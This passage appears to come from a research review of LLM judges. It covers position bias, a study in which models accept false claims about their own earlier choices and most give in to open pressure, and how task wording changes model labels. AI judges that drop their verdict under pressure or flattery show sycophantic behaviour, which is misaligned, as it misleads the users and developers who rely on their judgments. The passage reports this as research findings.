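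With the randomness in their output set to the minimum, the models chose colors almost entirely by position. Each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at every quality level. To test whether the models had no preference and were just breaking ties, the researchers increased the randomness and repeated each comparison many times in both orders. They found a significant preference for one color in eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality level, so position had been hiding real preferences.

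In an example from the paper, a model values option A at 5.0 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so balancing the order produces a tie. If random noise shifts the first option's value by up to 0.4 in either direction, B wins 62.5% of the time, averaged across both orders.

These three models are much weaker than the judges developers use in late 2026, so the size of the effect may be different in current judges. Newer judges can still be affected, though, as the large swings in RRM-7B's scores showed. A judge whose bias changes direction with the quality of the answers would also be hard to correct with a single position term.

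Wu tested a different weakness in 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer, for example with "Great, so you preferred Response A." Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

The models could easily spot the mistake because they could reread their own explanations. When they had given only a letter at first, acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Openly pressuring the models to change their minds worked far better than making a false claim, and the median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models with usable results.

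This experiment did not vary order, gain-loss wording or comparison format, so it provides no direct evidence about those effects. Nobody normally argues with a judge that scores answers in a training run, so the results matter more for systems in which a judge discusses its verdict with a user or another model.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (September 2026) compared models and people more directly by having seven models label the same 3,000 tweets that people had labeled for *Annotation Sensitivity*. They used 12 versions of the task, which varied whether the model gave both labels together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it stated its confidence.

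The models were very consistent when the task stayed the same, with a median chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 between repeated runs, but agreement fell to 0.76 between different versions of the task. A developer who only repeats the same prompt would therefore overestimate how stable a judge is.

Effects in people did not predict effects in models. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points. The same change raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the question about offensive language came first. The models also differed from one another. When shown six tweets at once, three models labeled more tweets as hate speech and four labeled fewer.

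Overall, changing the task affected the models' results more than the people's. The standard deviation across versions was 1.4 times as large for models as for people on offensive language and 1.9 times as large on hate speech, although people and models did not see the same set of versions. The models' stated confidence could not replace testing other versions, because asking for it changed the labels and showing tweets in groups of six lowered the confidence.

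As with the human labels, some of these shifts would cancel out when two answers are compared, and the researchers didn't train any models on the labels. But the study gives developers good reason not to assume that a question they tested on people will work the same way for an AI judge. Reiter and colleagues recommend trying at least two reasonable versions of a task on the same items, and repeating the test for each candidate model.
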